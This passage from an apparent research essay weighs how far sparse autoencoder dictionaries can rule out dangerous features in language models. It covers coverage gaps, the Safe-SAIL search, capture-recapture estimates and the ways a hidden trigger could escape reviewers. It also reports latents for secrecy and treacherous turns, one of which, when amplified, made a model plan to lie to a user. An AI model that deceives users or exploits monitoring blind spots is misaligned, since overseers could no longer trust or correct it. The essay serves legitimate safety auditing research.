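In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq argued that such percentages make SAEs look much better than they are. Zeroing a whole layer wrecks a model, so $L_0$ is very high and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If $L$ is 2, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is 2.9 and $L_0$ is 12, the score is 91%, but the model's probability for the correct token has typically fallen by almost 60%. Bushnaq preferred to measure the compute needed to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. By this measure, inserting one of the best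 SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was a tenth, for an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. An SAE could also miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the loss only slightly if the missing features are rarely needed.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for specific concepts that had no latent. Sonnet could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. More common concepts were more likely to have their own latent. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents ever fired, and a concept that occurred about once in 12 million tokens had a roughly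 even chance of having one. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents for the same chance. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that finding all the features with existing methods would take far more compute than training Sonnet had.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction through a combination of others. For example, latents for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. This helps someone who trains a monitor on all the latents, but a reviewer who reads them one at a time would find none for New York City. If a dangerous trigger were represented this way, each latent might look harmless.

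### Why the error may not disappear

The error would be less worrying if it were a random remainder that shrank steadily as dictionaries grew. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it is neither. They studied public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation. This splits the error into two parts:

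$$x-\hat{x} = Bx + n(x) .$$

The linear part, $Bx$, typically accounted for about half of the error, though its share ranged from 15% to 72%. Its size suggests that SAEs fail to learn whole regions of activation space. The linear part shrank in larger SAEs, as expected if it contains features that a larger dictionary can learn. In the middle layers, however, the nonlinear part, $n(x)$, stayed about the same size at a given level of sparsity. If that trend continues, making SAEs wider will never bring the error to zero.

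The nonlinear part was also harder to break down. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and produced slightly less interpretable latents. Engels and colleagues concluded that the nonlinear part probably does not consist of ordinary features that a bigger dictionary would capture. This is only partly reassuring for a claim that nothing dangerous remains. The nonlinear error is less likely to contain many missing directions, but whatever it does contain may be impossible to list as directions at all. It also affects the model's output, since it harmed the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

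Larger SAEs mostly performed poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. An auditor could use this to predict which passages an SAE will represent least reliably. It also means that checking with several SAEs does not give the auditor independent chances to catch a problem.

These results date from 2024, and newer SAEs still leave a noticeable error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that fully trained SAEs with a modern design explained about 85% of the variance in real activations. They mainly wanted to know whether explaining that much variance means an SAE has found the true features. To test this, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were active at a time, and the most common appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. They trained four kinds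 of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other designs still recovered almost none.

Better reconstruction does not necessarily solve the problem. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports an experiment on artificial data with features that occur inside one another. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in 200 training runs, but none of them recovered the true dictionary. The closest latent to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with it, and about ten times as many latents were active as there were features present. These runs covered 10 of the 165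 planned combinations of settings, so other settings might do better. Still, the codes in these runs were complete only in the sense that they retained nearly all the information about the activations. A reviewer looking for an entry that matched a particular feature would not have found one.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs on real activations with SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the restricted SAEs could still learn a lot. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. But the comparison shows that a dictionary can pass the usual tests while most of each direction is arbitrary.

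### Listing only the dangerous features

If a full list of features is out of reach, a list of the safety-relevant ones might be enough. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive attempt to produce one. It trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and published descriptions of 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. The training text was about these same subjects, which should make it easier to find features that are rare in ordinary text.

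To find the relevant latents, they collected texts about a dangerous subject and had a language model rewrite each one to remove the subject while changing as little else as possible. In one pair, a report of a fatal stabbing and shooting at a foot spa became a report of a scuffle there. They kept a latent if at least three-quarters of its firings were on the originals and it fired on more than a fifth of the originals. In a category with 100 pairs, a latent that fires on 30 originals and 5 rewrites passes, since 30 of its 35 firings are on originals. A latent that fires on 10 originals and no rewrites fails because it fires on too few originals, even though it perfectly identifies something narrower than the subject. The rule favours latents useful for describing a subject and could discard one that responds only to an unusual trigger.

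A language model then described each latent that passed. To check a description, another model used it to predict where the latent would fire. Weng and colleagues cut the cost of this check by 55% by asking for predictions about segments of text instead of single tokens. The average correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.33 with the best of the three models they tried for writing descriptions. A reviewer who relied on the descriptions would therefore have only a rough idea of what many of the latents do.

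The number of safety-related latents depended heavily on how many latents the SAE could use at once. The following results are for SAEs trained on the same MLP layer, each with 20,480 latents:

| Latents active per token | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

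The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error had no safety-related latents. A developer who chose it for its accuracy would have found nothing when searching it for dangerous content, even though the model certainly represents violence and pornography. Weng and colleagues explain that dangerous subjects occupy a small part of activation space, and that an SAE allowed to use many latents at once has few latents for any small part.

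They sensibly preferred the setting that produced the most safety-related latents and the most detailed descriptions. But the setting with the highest count isn't necessarily complete. Some of the 1,160 latents have nearly identical descriptions, and a different setting might find something this one misses.

The researchers also found a possible gap in one of their four domains. Three latents tracked whether the model treated a web address as pornographic, and they worked for most of the 20 sites tested. But the model confidently described OnlyFans as adult content while all three latents barely activated. Either the model relied on undiscovered features, or it associated the site only weakly with explicit material.

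The larger gap is in the choice of domains. Weng and colleagues leave deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' goals) and self-replication for future work. These are much closer than pornography to what developers want to rule out, and they are harder to list in this way. Texts about violence are easy to find, but a text about deception may activate a model's knowledge of deception without revealing whether the model is deceiving anyone.

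### How would anyone know that the list is complete?

There is no true list of features to compare a dictionary against, and the dictionary's size does not show whether it is complete. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that researchers choose that size without knowing how many features there are. The number of neurons in an MLP layer is known, but that does not show that the descriptions of those neurons are complete.

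Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two searches of a model found $n_1$ and $n_2$ dangerous features, with $m$ in common, the same reasoning would give a total of about

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} .$$

Two lists of 80 features with 64 in common would give an estimated total of 100. The estimate assumes that the searches miss features independently. If both miss the same 50 rare features, the true total is 150 but the estimate is still 100. SAEs tend to miss the same rare features, so this method would probably make a list look more complete than it is.

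Researchers can also check a dictionary against a list of concepts from another source, as Templeton and colleagues did with the boroughs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) did something similar with labelled images and found two problems. First, matches were poor for rare concepts. For example, none of the four images retrieved for birds with purple underparts showed such a bird. Second, larger dictionaries scored higher even when untrained, because having more latents makes a chance match more likely. A check of this kind should therefore include an untrained dictionary of the same size for comparison, and even then it covers only the dangers that someone has thought to list.

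We could estimate coverage directly by planting dangerous features and counting how many the search finds. If it found all of 300 planted features, we could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of features like them. At a 1% miss rate, the search would have a 37% chance of finding all of 100 dangerous features, assuming each is found or missed independently. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at least 95%, the search would have to find about 6,000 planted features without a miss. These estimates apply to natural features only if they are as easy to find as planted ones, and evidence from auditing suggests that many are not.

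### Would a complete list be enough?

Even a complete list would almost certainly contain dangerous-looking entries. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for secrecy, for biding one's time and for treacherous turns, in which someone waits for an advantage and then betrays an ally. Amplifying the secrecy latent made the model plan to lie to a user. The researchers were not surprised that such latents exist and were more interested in when they become active.

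The developer therefore has to make a different claim. If $S$ is the set of dangerous latents and $C$ is the set of situations in which they ought to be silent, the claim is

$$f_i(x)=0 \quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } S \text{ and every } x \text{ in } C .$$

This brings back the problem the list was supposed to solve, because the claim again covers every input in a very large set. To avoid testing them all, the developer would have to show from the network's circuits that no input in $C$ can activate those latents.

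The latents would also have to fire whenever the model uses the corresponding feature. Templeton and colleagues could measure how often a latent's firings fit its description, but had more difficulty measuring how often it failed to fire when it should have. Encouragingly, they found that latents learned entirely from text also responded to images of the same things, so a dictionary may work on some inputs very unlike its training data.

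Even with reliable latents, judging each entry separately would not settle whether the model is safe, because harmless features can combine into something dangerous. In one example from Safe-SAIL, the network also represented the combination. When the model received a request in English about child trafficking, early layers responded to separate words for trade and family, later layers had latents for trafficking and exploitation, and the model refused. A reviewer could have found the combination on the list. In Hindi, several of the same latents fired weakly or not at all, and the model gave a harmful answer. The study does not establish that this weak or missing activation caused the failure. If it did, the danger came from protective features that did not activate strongly enough, not from any entry that was dangerous in itself.

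A narrower claim is much easier to support. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one particular, well-described dangerous feature. A search that would find it 99% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance that the feature is there falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.01}{0.1\times 0.01+0.9} \approx 0.1\% .$$

If the search would find it only 60% of the time (the share of London boroughs that had latents), the chance falls to about 4%. Either result could reasonably affect a decision about release. The search could use a probe or a set of neurons as easily as an SAE. The calculation requires knowing how often the search succeeds. Developers can estimate this for a danger they can describe and plant in test models, but not for one that nobody has imagined.
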